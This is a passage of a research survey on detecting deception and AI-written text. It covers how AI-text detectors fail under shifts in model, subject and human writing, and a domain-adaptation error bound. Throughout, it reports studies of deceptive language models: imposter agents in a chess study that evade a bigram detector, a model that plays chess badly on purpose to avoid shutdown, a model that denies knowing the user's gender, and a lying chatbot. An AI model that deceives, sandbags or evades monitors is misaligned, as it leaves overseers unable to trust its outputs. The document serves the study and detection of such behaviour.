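AUROC does distinguish those cases, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose the log-odds totals follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 2, centered on −6 for honest messages and +4 for deceptive ones. A threshold of zero catches 97.7% of the deceptive messages and wrongly flags about 0.1% of the honest ones. F1 is 0.99 if there are three honest messages for each deceptive one, and AUROC is almost exactly 1 whatever the ratio.

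If the deceptive messages lose most of their markers, their average score might drop to −4. They still score higher than honest messages on average, and AUROC is 0.76, but only 2.3% of them exceed the threshold, so F1 is 0.04. If their average drops to −6, the scores no longer distinguish the two classes and AUROC is 0.5. If it drops to −8, as could happen when markers of one class become more common in the other, AUROC is 0.24. F1 is below 0.05 in all three cases, even though the scores are still informative in the first, uninformative in the second, and would work better reversed in the third.

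Detectors of AI-written text have a similar problem with fixed thresholds. *DetectRL-X* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) took its thresholds from the training data. For a detector based on average word probability, the F1 averaged over both classes was 0.669 on an in-distribution test and 0.268 on texts with inserted, deleted or substituted characters. Labelling everything as human would give 0.333 with equal numbers of human and AI texts. The score probably fell because the character changes make words less predictable, which puts the altered AI text on the human side of the threshold.

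A detector with a high AUROC can also miss most AI texts when few false alarms are allowed. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, fine-tuned a neural network on one collection of human and AI texts and tested it on another. Its AUROC was 0.920, but at a false positive rate of 1% it caught only 4.2% of the AI texts. At that rate, the threshold has to be above the scores of 99% of the human texts. If even a few per cent of the human texts score near the maximum, hardly any AI text can exceed the threshold. Those few human texts barely affect AUROC, because it is an average over all pairs of one human text and one AI text.

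The two kinds of detector made opposite errors. The chess detector missed deceptive messages, while Shen and colleagues found that their network labeled many human texts on unfamiliar subjects as AI-written with near certainty. An n-gram detector could also wrongly flag honest text if writers in a new setting happened to use phrases that marked deception in the old one.

### A bound on the error after a shift

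Ben-David and colleagues proved a limit on how badly a classifier can do on new data. They call the training setting the source and the new setting the target. H is the set of all rules that the training could have produced. For the chess detector, H contains every possible choice of 5,000 weights and a constant. Their bound applies to any rule h in H:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The **target error** ε_T(h) is the share of messages in the new setting that the rule labels wrongly. The **source error** ε_S(h) is the same share in the training setting. An in-distribution test measures the source error, which was close to zero for the chess detector.

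The **divergence** d(S, T) measures how far the texts have changed in ways that affect how the rules in H classify them. Any two rules disagree on some share of the source messages and some share of the target messages. The divergence is twice the largest difference between those two shares, taken over all pairs of rules. It requires no labels, because it compares the rules only with each other.

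In the Poisson example, half the divergence is at least 0.24. A rule that flags every message with a marker and a rule that flags nothing disagree on the messages that have a marker. Those make up 25.6% of all messages when imposters use five markers each on average, and 1.2% when they use 0.02, a difference of 24.4 percentage points. Adding the source error of 0.009 gives just over 0.25, which is also the actual error of the marker rule after the change.

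The last term, **λ**, is the lowest combined error that a single rule in H can achieve on source and target. A large λ means no rule in H works in both settings, so training on the source alone can't succeed. Concept shift increases λ because, if the same bigrams indicate deception in one setting and honesty in the other, any rule must be wrong in at least one of them.

For the chess messages, λ appears to be small. The detector trained on all four generations had an F1 of 0.993, which corresponds to an error rate of about 0.35% with three honest messages for each deceptive one. Even if most of those errors fell on a single generation, the combined error for two generations would probably be below 2%. So one set of bigram weights can work for both the second and fourth generations, but training on second-generation messages didn't favor those weights over ones that rely on the old markers.

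The later messages did contain usable differences. A detector trained and tested on the fourth generation scored 0.990, and Le Mercier and colleagues report that those imposters stood out because they lacked typically honest bigrams. Honest recommendations contained 16.8 of these bigrams on average, and the imposters' contained 0.3. That gap may not have existed in second-generation messages, and a detector could classify those messages without it by using thousands of deceptive markers.

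However, each detector selects its 5,000 bigrams from its own training texts, so the detector trained on all generations could include bigrams that were rare or absent in the second generation. λ could be larger for the second-generation detector's list, and the pooled score can't show by how much.

### What the bound can't predict

The bound limits the error rate, which has the same weakness as accuracy when deception is the rarer class. If one message in four is deceptive and honest agents write as before, only the deceptive quarter can differ between the settings, so half the divergence can't exceed 0.25. The bound then guarantees an error of at most about 0.26 plus λ. A program that flags nothing has an error of 0.25, so a detector can meet this guarantee while missing every imposter.

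The bound also doesn't distinguish shortcuts from better rules. The rule h affects the right-hand side only through its source error, so two detectors with the same source error get the same bound, even if one relies on the wording of a prompt and the other on something that deceivers can't avoid. The bound is only an upper limit, so a large value doesn't mean that a detector will fail.

In practice, nobody can calculate all the terms. Estimating λ requires labelled messages from the new setting, and Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough of those wouldn't need to adapt an old classifier. Estimating the divergence from samples adds another term:

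sampling term = 4 × √[(2D × ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m]

Here m is the number of unlabelled texts from each setting, and the bound holds with probability 1 − δ. The VC dimension, d, measures how flexible the set of rules is. For a linear classifier it is the number of weights plus one, or 5,001 for the chess detector. With 3,712 messages from each generation and δ at 0.05, the sampling term is about 20, although no error rate can exceed 1. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take roughly 325 million messages from each generation.

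Ben-David and colleagues used the bound to predict which product categories would transfer well, and didn't intend it for such calculations. They describe their review data as "much too small for the bound to yield meaningful numerical results". To roughly measure how much two categories diverged, they trained a linear classifier to tell their reviews apart. The easier that was, the worse a sentiment classifier trained on one category tended to do on the other. When the sources were books and DVDs and the target was clothing, the distance term alone was well above 0.5, the error rate of random guessing, but the ranking of the categories was still informative.

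That kind of prediction requires some texts from the new setting, and there were none to compare with the second-generation messages until the fourth-generation imposters had written something. Customers who review clothes also aren't trying to defeat a classifier trained on book reviews. Many different changes in wording can diverge equally from the training texts, and someone trying to evade a particular detector will look for the change on which it does worst.

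## How do AI-text detectors fare on new models and subjects?

In the chess study, the bigram detector's F1 fell to 0.017 after Le Mercier and colleagues told the imposters which phrases to avoid. Most people who use a language model aren't trying to evade any particular detector, but the text that detectors receive still changes as companies release new models, people use them for new subjects, and human writing changes over the years. Several studies measure how much these changes harm detectors of AI-written text. Most test neural networks, but a few include detectors that count words or short word sequences.

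### Detectors that count words

The PAN competition in detecting AI-written text has kept a TF-IDF classifier as a baseline, and PAN's *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2026* (2026) lists it again. In the 2025 round, Larson's detector, which used common words, bigrams and punctuation, had an F1 of 0.961 on the validation texts and 0.829 on the final test. The TF-IDF baseline scored 0.827 on that test. AI wrote 71% of the validation texts, and with that mix a program that flagged every text would also score 0.827, so the error rates are more informative than F1. The baseline missed 15.3% of the AI texts and flagged 20.1% of the human ones.

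Ordinary changes in models and subjects probably don't account for the whole drop from 0.961 to 0.829. According to *Overview of PAN 2026* (2026), the 2025 round tested detectors against unknown modifications meant to hide the signs of AI writing. The drop was moderate even with this deliberate disguise.

Human writing can also move away from a detector's training text. In *Hitting a Moving Target*, Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026) imagined that language models had become common just after 2010, so that only older abstracts could serve as examples of human writing. They applied the word-frequency method from *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, which estimates the AI share of a whole collection. It estimated that 2.3% of sentences were AI-written in human abstracts from 2010, and 15.1% in those from 2020, two years before ChatGPT. The true figure is practically zero in both years. Scientists'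 vocabulary had changed, apparently in part towards words that are also common in AI rewrites.

Studies of AI use in current papers have a similar problem, although their human training text is usually less than ten years older than the papers they examine. Ren and colleagues trained neural detectors on text from 2020 and applied them to later abstracts. The detectors' estimate of the rise in AI use was more than three times the estimate from a method that also learns from unlabelled recent text. Kobak and colleagues partly avoid this problem in their study of excess words by extending the earlier trend in each word's frequency instead of assuming that human usage stays the same.

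### From one collection of answers to another

Baidya and colleagues compared many kinds of detector on the same two collections. HC3 has 23,363 questions, each with a human answer and a ChatGPT answer. ELI5 has 15,000 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, with answers by Reddit users and by Mistral-7B. AI answers are usually longer, so a detector could do well just by measuring length. To prevent this, the researchers paired each human answer with an AI answer whose word count was within 20% of its own.

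The simplest detectors used 22 measurements, such as average sentence length, comma density and the rate of repeated bigrams, but didn't record which bigrams occurred. One was a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. After training on ELI5, it had an AUROC of 0.962 on new ELI5 answers and 0.634 on HC3. A logistic regression on the same measurements did worse on ELI5 (0.845) but better on HC3 (0.743). The forest is more flexible, which seems to have let it fit quirks of the ELI5 collection.

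The model most like an n-gram detector in this comparison is a small neural network that learns patterns of two to five consecutive tokens (words or pieces of words). Its score fell from 0.998 on ELI5 to 0.843 on HC3. A stylometric model, which used more than 60 measurements of style, fell from 0.997 to 0.904. These measurements included the density of stock phrases like "it is worth noting" and how much the text's predictability varied from sentence to sentence. RoBERTa, one of the fine-tuned networks, fell from almost exactly 1 to 0.966.

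In the opposite direction, with training on HC3 and testing on ELI5, the random forest scored 0.783, the token-pattern network 0.830, the stylometric model 0.863 and RoBERTa 0.974. The four detectors rank in the same order in both directions. DeBERTa, another fine-tuned network, transferred less well than RoBERTa, scoring 0.876 in this direction. Baidya and colleagues report an in-distribution AUROC of at least 0.994 for all five of their fine-tuned networks, but their detailed results support this only for the other four. When trained and tested on the same dataset, DeBERTa scored 0.991 on HC3 and 0.953 on ELI5.

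These tests change the language model completely but the subject much less. About 69% of HC3's questions come from the same Reddit forum as ELI5, so much of the human writing in both is similar. That makes the random forest's 0.634 look worse, since most of the human answers should have resembled those in its training data. Baidya and colleagues also cut Mistral's answers off at 150 tokens, so many of them probably end mid-sentence. A detector trained on ELI5 could learn to look for unfinished answers, which have nothing to do with Mistral's style and wouldn't help it recognise ChatGPT's answers.

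### Changing one thing at a time

Xia and colleagues separated the effects of prompt, model and subject. They collected 12,000 human texts, divided equally among scientific abstracts, news articles, product reviews and answers to questions. Seven language models each wrote a counterpart to every text with each of six kinds of prompt. Xia and colleagues removed giveaways such as an opening "Certainly!" and then trained two networks separately on every combination of prompt, model and subject, which produced 336 detectors.

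Accuracy was nearly perfect when the test texts came from the same combination of prompt, model and subject as the training texts. New prompts usually lowered accuracy only a little, but it fell to between 80% and 89% when only the training texts or only the test texts came from a prompt that included three human-written examples. A new model lowered accuracy more in some pairings, and detectors trained on text by Qwen or Solar did poorly on text by Llama. A new subject lowered it the most. Detectors trained on abstracts were right as little as 57% of the time on news articles, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Those trained on reviews or answers did better on news.

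Shen and colleagues also changed only the subject, using MAGE, a collection that covers ten kinds of text and 27 language models. They trained RoBERTa on nine kinds and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for each kind. With the threshold set to flag 1% of human texts, the detector caught an average of 58.8% of the AI texts, compared with 80.1% when it had trained on all ten kinds. Across the held-out kinds, the rate ranged from 27.4% to 86.6%.

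The most direct comparison between the effects of a new subject and a new model comes from results on FAID, a collection of academic writing. The detector has to decide whether a text is human-written, AI-written or a mixture. Its accuracy was 93.7% on familiar subjects and models, and 92.7% on academic texts involving unfamiliar models. On essays for IELTS, an English-language exam, it was 72.7% with familiar models and 67.7% with unfamiliar ones. With familiar models, the new subject lowered accuracy by about 21 percentage points, while new models lowered it by between one and five.

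Baidya and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested detectors trained on HC3 with answers from five other language models. RoBERTa's AUROC was between 0.976 and 0.993 on HC3 questions. On ELI5 questions, DeBERTa's was between 0.499 and 0.607 across the models. For some of these models, the detector was no better than chance at telling human from AI text.

They also checked whether detectors did worse on models whose text was further from ChatGPT's, using a neural network's representation of the text to measure the distance. If anything, the opposite was true, since two Qwen models were among the closest to ChatGPT and caused the largest drops in performance. The relationship was statistically significant in only one of six comparisons, and five models are too few to establish a rule. Still, a detector may not work on a new model just because its writing resembles the old one's.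 A measure of distance had predicted losses much better in the product reviews of Ben-David and colleagues.

Wu and colleagues tested detectors on text in eight languages, including Arabic, Chinese and Russian. The two-model method Binoculars had an F1, averaged over both classes, of 0.759 on a mixture of all eight and 0.737 on languages that weren't used to set its threshold. A detector based on average word probability fell from 0.669 to 0.627. Wu and colleagues report that fine-tuned networks lost more than such methods when the language changed, but the networks started from a much higher level. The best network averaged 0.956 over eight kinds of test, including the change of language. It must therefore have scored at least 0.646 on new languages, because it could score no more than 1 on each of the other seven tests.

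### Older and newer language models

David (2026), in *On the Generalizability of AI-Generated Text Detection*, trained a separate RoBERTa detector for each of four OpenAI models and tested each on text by all four. The oldest model, GPT-3.5, dates from March 2023 and the newest, o4-mini, from April 2025. The figures below are the percentage of AI texts each detector caught when it wrongly flagged 1% of human texts, averaged over ten training runs.

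The GPT-3.5 detector caught 97% of GPT-3.5's texts, 92% of GPT-4o's, 57% of GPT-4.1's and only 22% of o4-mini's. The o4-mini detector caught 98% of o4-mini's texts and 56% of GPT-3.5's. The GPT-3.5 detector had about five times as many training texts per subject as the o4-mini detector, so a shortage of training data can't explain why it did worse on the other model's texts. One possible explanation is that GPT-3.5's texts contain a few obvious patterns that its detector relied on and that later models' texts lack, while the o4-mini detector had to learn subtler patterns that GPT-3.5's texts partly share.

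The results for Anthropic's models don't support David's general conclusion that detectors trained on newer models transfer better to older ones than the other way round. A detector trained on Claude 3 Opus, the oldest of the four models, caught 58% of the texts by Claude 4 Sonnet, the newest, while one trained on Claude 4 Sonnet caught 48% of the texts by Claude 3 Opus. In all three pairs that include Opus, detectors transferred better from the older model to the newer one. Opus was also the hardest of the four to detect with a detector trained on the same model's text (85%), so which direction works better may depend on how recognisable each model's text is rather than on the model's age.

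Commercial detectors have the same problem, at least for a while. When OpenAI released GPT 5.4 on March 5, 2026, Ren and colleagues had it rewrite scientific abstracts and submitted the results to Pangram, a widely used detector that had been nearly perfect on older models. Pangram classified only 34% of the abstracts as AI-written or AI-assisted. Pangram itself reported catching 99.5% of GPT 5.4's text at the time. Ren and colleagues don't know why the results differ, but suggest that the length of the texts and their choice of prompt may have played a part. The 34% is therefore a result for short, rewritten abstracts, not Pangram's general success rate on the model. A new version of Pangram in May did much better.

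In the same study, Ren and colleagues trained their own detectors to judge single sentences. These usually caught more than 89% of the AI text when the training and test sentences came from the same model. But a detector trained on Llama 3.3 caught 55% of the sentences by gpt-oss-120b, a newer open model from OpenAI. The newer model's text evidently still differed from human writing, since a detector trained on it could identify it. The detector trained on Llama 3.3 had learned differences that were less useful for identifying the newer model's text.

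Detectors that need no training can also fail on newer models. The word-probability detectors that Baidya and colleagues tested did about equally well on ChatGPT and Mistral-7B, but both models are old. When David applied Binoculars to academic text, it caught 62% of GPT-3.5's texts at a false positive rate of 1%, but none of those by GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. On creative writing, its detection rate fell from 99% for GPT-3.5 to between 27% and 40% for the newer models. Binoculars relies on AI text being unusually predictable to the language models it uses for comparison, rather than on a list of markers that could go out of date. Text from newer models seems to be less predictable in this way, particularly in formal prose.

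### Which changes in language go with failure?

Xia and colleagues looked for features of language that could explain why some detectors transferred badly. For each of 80 features, such as the frequency of past-tense verbs, they calculated

shift = (human − AI in the training texts) − (human − AI in the test texts)

They then computed the correlation between this shift and the detector's accuracy. When the language model changed, the strongest correlation for DeBERTa was with past-tense verbs, at 0.416, and for RoBERTa with the pronoun "it", at 0.385. Squaring 0.416 gives 0.17, so shifts in past-tense use account for about a sixth of the variation in DeBERTa's accuracy. When the prompt changed, the correlations were much weaker, at 0.12 or less.

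When the subject changed, passive verbs had the strongest correlation, at just under 0.30 for both networks. Abstracts contain many passives, which may be one reason why detectors trained on them do badly on other texts. But after a strict correction for testing 80 features at once, no feature remained significant for either network when the subject changed, whereas 15 remained significant for DeBERTa and 28 for RoBERTa when the model changed. Xia and colleagues suspect that a change of subject, which caused the largest losses in performance, alters many things at once, with no single feature responsible.

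Some correlations within a single combination of model and subject were above 0.7. For product reviews by Llama, for example, changes in the number of short sentences closely tracked the loss of accuracy from one prompt to another. Each of these figures is the highest of 80 correlations, calculated from only 36 pairs of prompts. If the pairs were independent, the highest correlation would typically be a little over 0.4 by chance, so 0.7 probably reflects more than chance, but several of the lower figures may not.

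The method also can't detect differences between texts that hurt transfer equally in both directions. Swapping the training and test texts changes the sign of the shift but not its size. If a large difference in some feature between abstracts and news made transfer equally bad both ways, the two cases would cancel out and the correlation would be close to zero. The correlations can therefore help explain why transfer is worse in one direction than the other, but not why transfer between two kinds of text is hard in general.

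### Missed AI text and wrongly flagged people

Low accuracy can mean that a detector misses AI text, which lets a machine-written essay pass, or that it flags human writing, which may lead to a false accusation of cheating.

The token-pattern network that Baidya and colleagues trained on ELI5 mostly erred on HC3 by missing AI answers. Its average probability of AI authorship was 0.45 for AI answers and 0.07 for human ones. RoBERTa, trained on HC3 and tested on ELI5, made the opposite error and flagged human answers as AI-written. It gave AI answers an average probability of 0.999, so it must have caught nearly all of them. Its accuracy was 79.7% with equal numbers of human and AI answers, so it flagged about 41% of the human ones. The same calculation for DeBERTa gives about 85%. RoBERTa still had the highest AUROC of any detector in that test.

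Suppose a teacher checks 100 essays, ten of them written by AI, with a detector that catches all ten but also flags 41% of the human essays. It would flag about 47 essays, 37 of them written by students, so nearly four out of five accusations would be false.

These detectors' scores also don't show when a verdict is unreliable. When Shen and colleagues tested a detector on unfamiliar kinds of text, it gave 3,019 of 5,000 human texts (60.4%) a probability of at least 0.95 of being AI-written. Of its near-certain verdicts, 69% were correct, and almost all the errors were human texts labelled as AI. Its average AUROC was still 0.934, because most AI texts scored even closer to 1. A teacher who saw "98% AI" beside a student's essay could not tell from that score that the subject was new to the detector.

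Detectors also wrongly flag more human text as human writing changes. Ren and colleagues trained a neural detector on sentences from 2010, and it wrongly flagged 14.1% of human sentences from 2010 and 26.6% of those from 2020. This problem may become harder to correct over time, because developers can generate more text with a new language model but can't be sure that a person wrote a text they find online today. Ren and colleagues note that verified human writing from after 2022 is expensive, since the surest way to get it is to pay people to write and make sure they don't use AI.

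A phrase-counting detector may be somewhat less likely than a neural network to flag human writing on new subjects as AI-generated, because a text with no familiar phrases gets a score close to the prior. A neural network can give an unfamiliar text an extreme score in either direction. But counting methods can still mistake human writing for AI text. The word-frequency method overestimated AI use in human abstracts from 2020, and PAN's TF-IDF baseline flagged a fifth of the human texts.

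### How close to zero do the scores get?

The table lists results by measure because equal drops in AUROC and F1 don't mean the same thing. "Before" refers to text of the same kind as the training text or, for detectors that need no training, text from older models.

| Measure | What changed | Detector | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC (chance is 0.5) | Model and collection | Random forest, 22 measurements (Baidya and colleagues) | 0.962 | 0.634 |
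| AUROC | Model and collection | Token patterns (Baidya and colleagues) | 0.998 | 0.843 |
| AUROC | Model and collection | Stylometric model (Baidya and colleagues) | 0.997 | 0.904 |
| AUROC | Model and collection | RoBERTa (Baidya and colleagues) | 1.000 | 0.966 |
| AUROC | Subject | RoBERTa (Shen and colleagues) | 0.982 | 0.934 |
| AI text caught at 1% false positives (chance is 1%) | Subject | RoBERTa (Shen and colleagues) | 80.1% | 58.8% |
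| AI text caught at 1% false positives | Subject and models | RoBERTa, worst case (Shen and colleagues) | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| AI text caught at 1% false positives | GPT-3.5 to o4-mini | RoBERTa (David) | 97% | 22% |
| AI text caught at 1% false positives | o4-mini to GPT-3.5 | RoBERTa (David) | 98% | 56% |
| AI text caught at 1% false positives | GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, academic text | Binoculars (David) | 62% | 0% |
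| AI text caught at the usual threshold | Llama 3.3 to gpt-oss-120b | Sentence detector (Ren and colleagues) | usually over 89% | 55% |
| AI text caught at the usual threshold | Older models to GPT 5.4 | Pangram (Ren and colleagues) | nearly all | 34% |
| Accuracy (chance is 50%) | Prompt, hardest case | Fine-tuned networks (Xia and colleagues) | nearly 100% | 80–89% |
| Accuracy | Subject, hardest case | Fine-tuned networks (Xia and colleagues) | nearly 100% | 57% |
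| F1 for AI text | Validation to final test, with some disguised texts | Words, bigrams and punctuation (Larson) | 0.961 | 0.829 |
| F1 averaged over both classes | Language | Binoculars (Wu and colleagues) | 0.759 | 0.737 |
| AI share estimated for human text (truly about 0%) | Human writing, 2010 to 2020 | Word frequencies (Ren and colleagues) | 2.3% | 15.1% |

Detection rates can fall near zero even when no one is trying to evade the detector, but only where it may flag no more than 1% of human texts. Binoculars caught none of GPT-4o's academic texts under that limit, though its scores still separated most AI texts from most human ones, with an AUROC of 0.88. David reports an accuracy of 81% for Binoculars on the same texts. That figure must come from a more lenient threshold, because a detector that catches no AI texts can't be right much more than half the time on a balanced set.

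The detector behind the 3.4% result failed more completely. Shen and colleagues trained it on peer reviews of scientific papers and tested it on MAGE, where its AUROC was 0.533, so no threshold could have made it useful. The detector trained on MAGE's ten kinds of text had an AUROC of 0.931 on peer reviews. It did even better on HC3, where it caught 89.6% of the AI answers at a false positive rate of 1%. Training on a single kind of text seems especially risky, but variety doesn't always help, as the MAGE detector caught only 3.8% of the AI texts in FAID.

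At their usual thresholds, the detectors' performance dropped sharply, but not nearly as far as in the chess result. The detector that went from abstracts to news was 57% accurate. Assuming equal numbers of human and AI texts, if every error was a missed AI text, it caught 14% of the AI texts and its F1 was 0.25. If every error was a wrongly flagged human text, its F1 was 0.70. Pangram's 34% detection rate corresponds to an F1 of 0.51 on a balanced set, assuming no false alarms.

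A plausible reason for the difference is that the experimenters in the chess study chose which markers to remove, while a new model or subject removes some of the old markers and leaves others. Ordinary change can make a detector unfit for use, particularly where false accusations do serious harm, but it probably wouldn't have brought the chess detector down to 0.017.

That judgement is tentative for n-gram detectors, because none of these studies trained a plain bigram classifier on one generation of language models and tested it on a later one. The token-pattern network is the closest substitute, and its AUROC of 0.843 on a new model and collection suggests a large but partial loss of performance. A bigram detector with 5,000 fixed features might do worse, because it can't learn that two differently worded phrases have something in common.

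## Can deception be recognised from a model's text alone?

An agent in the chess discussion might write, "The rook move loses a pawn." This may be true, a mistake by a weak player who overlooked a defender, or a lie by an imposter who knows that the pawn is safe. The words are the same each time, so a program that reads nothing else must give them the same score. Wording can correlate with deception, sometimes very closely, but it can't establish whether a particular sentence is deceptive.

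For a whole collection of messages, the limit depends on how much the two classes overlap. Let p(x) be the share of deceptive messages that consist of exactly the text x, and q(x) the same share for honest messages. If there are equally many of each, the best possible detector assigns every text to the class that produces it more often, and its error rate is

lowest error = ½ × sum over all texts x of the smaller of p(x) and q(x)

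If no text comes from both classes, the lowest possible error rate is zero. If deceivers write the same texts as honest agents, with the same frequencies, it is ½, the same as a coin toss, and more training data or a larger network can't reduce it. In practice nobody knows p and q. Real detectors may also have error rates well above the minimum, so the failure of one detector doesn't prove that the texts contain no evidence.

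### What would settle the question

Checking a model's claims against the facts can help reveal deception, if somebody is able to do it. In the chess study, a strong chess program scored every move. But even in games without an imposter, honest agents recommended the best of the four candidate moves only 67% of the time, so bad advice is weak evidence of deceit. Imposters' advice also often did little harm. Le Mercier and colleagues examined 634 turns in which an imposter persuaded all three honest agents, and in 86% of them the imposter's move worsened the position by less than a third of a pawn.

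A suspicious reader can also mistake an honest error for deception. In one game with no imposter, the agents had read a warning that there might be one. Three of them accused the fourth, and one pointed out that the fourth agent had described a bishop on the wrong square. The description was false, but the agent that gave it was the deliberately weak, honest player.

A lie also depends on what the speaker believes. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, uses the common definition of a lie as a false statement by someone who believes it to be false. A model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It may instead have come to believe the claim, or it may repeat the sentence by reflex, without any belief about it. The chess study had direct evidence of what the imposters knew, because each one wrote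 an honest private analysis of its move before publishing the opposite judgement to the group. Anyone who saw both could identify the imposter, but the other agents saw only the published version.

Other statements by the same speaker can partly replace such private evidence. Cooney and colleagues trained a model to treat every user as a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. When asked directly, the model said it had no information about the user's gender, but it used the feminine "allée" when asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French. Either answer could be innocent by itself, but together they suggest that the denial was false.

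This evidence is still indirect, because different beliefs can lead to the same output. Cooney and colleagues also point out that proving a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection. A test set of verified lies can therefore include only lies that some method can already expose, and it may leave out the lies that are hardest to detect.

The survey *AI Deception* (2025) defines deception by its effects, which avoids the question of intention. A message is deceptive if it gives the reader a belief that conflicts with the sender's own, the reader acts reasonably on that belief, and the sender benefits or could benefit. This separates deception from hallucination, where a model produces unfounded content but gains nothing from the reader's response. Text alone is not enough to apply this definition, because one must also know what the sender and the reader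 believed and what the sender stood to gain.

### Fake hotel reviews

*Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination* (Ott, Choi and colleagues, 2011) compared 400 enthusiastic reviews of Chicago hotels, which online workers were paid to invent, with 400 five-star reviews from TripAdvisor. A classifier that used single words and bigrams labelled 89.6% of the reviews correctly, while three human judges scored between 53% and 62%. Genuine guests wrote more about details such as the bathroom and the floor they stayed on, while the paid writers, who were inventing their stays, wrote more about husbands and vacations.

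Those markers may indicate that the writer had never been to the hotel, or only that a worker was writing on assignment. *What Yelp Fake Review Filter Might Be Doing?* (Mukherjee and colleagues, 2013) tested the same kind of classifier on reviews that Yelp had filtered out as suspicious and found an accuracy of only 67.8%. Yelp's filter also makes mistakes, so some of the classifier's errors may come from the labels. *Towards a General Rule for Identifying Deceptive Opinion Spam* (Li, Ott and colleagues, 2014) trained classifiers on hotel reviews and tested them on reviews of restaurants and doctors. A word-based classifier still worked fairly well on restaurants but did little better than guessing on doctors.

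### An interrogation game

Deceptive chatbots can also leave verbal traces that people overlook. In *RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026), visitors to an Italian science festival questioned two chatbots about a fictional crime. Both ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, but one had to tell the truth and the other was allowed to lie. Players could ask each chatbot up to four questions before choosing which to shut off. They identified the deceiver in 235 of 415 completed games (56.6%), which is about 2.7 standard errors above chance but a small improvement in practice.

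The deceptive chatbot wrote differently on average:

| Average per answer | Truthful | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 75.1 | 70.7 |
| Hedging expressions, such as "perhaps" | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Question marks | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Ellipses | 0.004 | 0.024 |

Candussio and colleagues used these four markers as inputs to a logistic regression, mainly as differences between the two chatbots in each game. It picked the deceiver 75.6% of the time. The most useful marker was the number of questions the chatbot asked back, followed by hedging. Choosing the chatbot that wrote fewer words would have been right 60.8% of the time, which is also better than the players did.

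Players seem to have focused on content. Those who asked about specific facts of the case did slightly worse than the rest (52.8% against 59.5%), and so did those who accused a chatbot directly (50.6% against 60.2%). Both chatbots had the facts of the case, and an accusation gave the deceptive one a chance to deny it convincingly.

The comparison between the classifier and the players isn't quite fair, because the classifier learned from about 330 games with known answers before each test, while the players had no training. Its test games also used the same three stories, model and instructions as its training games, so 75.6% is an in-distribution result.

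The task was also easier than most real ones because the classifier compared two chatbots, given that exactly one was deceptive. A single answer is much weaker evidence. About 29.8% of the deceptive chatbot's answers contained a hedge, compared with 16.6% of the truthful chatbot's, so a hedge in one answer raises the probability of deception from 0.50 to only 0.64.

At least one of these markers, brevity, doesn't carry over to the chess study, where the later imposters wrote longer messages than honest agents.

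### Detectors trained on many kinds of lie

A language model trained to detect varied lies might learn signs more general than hedges and question marks. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues tested this in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (2026), using about 200,000 labelled responses from eight families of models in 12 settings. In one setting, a model that could solve a chess puzzle chose the wrong move after reading that too high a rating would get it shut down. In another, a model learned from earlier examples that a star marked the correct answer, then chose a starred wrong answer and gave other reasons for its choice.

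To label a response, the researchers asked the model a question neutrally, asked it again under pressure and looked for a contradiction. They then had OpenAI's GPT-5 review the candidate responses with all the background information, and about 25% of the labels changed. Some responses had originally been labelled as attempts to please the user when the model had only changed its answer at random.

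The researchers fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 models on about 5,000 transcripts at a time, each followed by a question such as "Did you lie?" On kinds of lie that were in the training data, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. When they trained on half the kinds and tested on the other half, AUROC stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than the same model without fine-tuning. Most of the improvement came from the first 400 examples, and combining more datasets didn't help on new kinds of lie.

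How well a detector transferred to other kinds of deception depended on surface similarity. A detector trained on one type of claimed inability also recognised deliberately bad chess, but training on factual lies didn't help with role-play. The detectors apparently learned shortcuts, such as recognising a model's claim that it can't do something.

Hopkins and colleagues offer three possible explanations but haven't tested them directly. First, a model may not be able to identify why it gave an answer. If it followed the star without recording that it had, its later justification is a sincere guess, and asking whether it lied can't reveal the cause. Second, some of the supposed lies may be reflexes, such as agreeing with a user because of how the question is phrased. Third, role-play may temporarily change what a model believes, so that a contradiction between two contexts isn't a lie. In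 the last two cases, some of the labels would be wrong, and the detector would learn to recognise agreement or a change of role instead of deception.

A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, did better without any training, with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 when asked whether a response was a lie. However, some versions of the question included the original instructions, which in certain settings explicitly told the responding model to lie. The labels also came from another language model, GPT-5, which agreed with a human annotator on 60% to 100% of a small sample, depending on the category. A near-perfect score therefore partly measures agreement between the two language models.

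### Judges that read for meaning

Le Mercier and colleagues also asked a language model to find the deceiver in two tests, with very different results. The judge was Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same model that played the imposters and most of the honest agents.

| Imposters in the test | Labelled examples in the prompt | Imposters caught | Precision | Honest agents flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132, mostly first-generation | 0 | 52 (39%) | 0.70 | not reported |
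| 240, one per strategy | 0 | 208 (87%) | 0.72 | 11.1% |
| 240, one per strategy | 5 | 239 (99.6%) | 0.81 | 7.8% |
| 240, one per strategy | 10 | 239 (99.6%) | 0.84 | 6.4% |

In the first test, the judge missed 61% of the imposters, usually because it expected an imposter to push a bad move and these agents argued sensibly for decent ones. Most of its false alarms were honest agents that had changed their minds after reading the others' analyses, which is the purpose of the discussion. Although the judge could follow the arguments, it still relied partly on surface signs. Most of the imposters it caught had made obvious slips, such as mentioning another agent's move too early, describing impossible piece positions, or repeating stock phrases from their prompts.

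The labelled examples can't explain the whole difference between the tests, since recall was already 87% without them. The choice of imposters doesn't obviously explain it either. Le Mercier and colleagues expected later generations of imposters to be harder for the judge to detect, because their instructions suppressed the slips that had exposed earlier ones, yet the judge did much better on the second test, which included those later generations. The change in prompt is a more likely cause. In the first test the judge read complete deliberations, while in the second it read the four opening analyses and one agent's recommendation, and had to decide whether that agent was an imposter.

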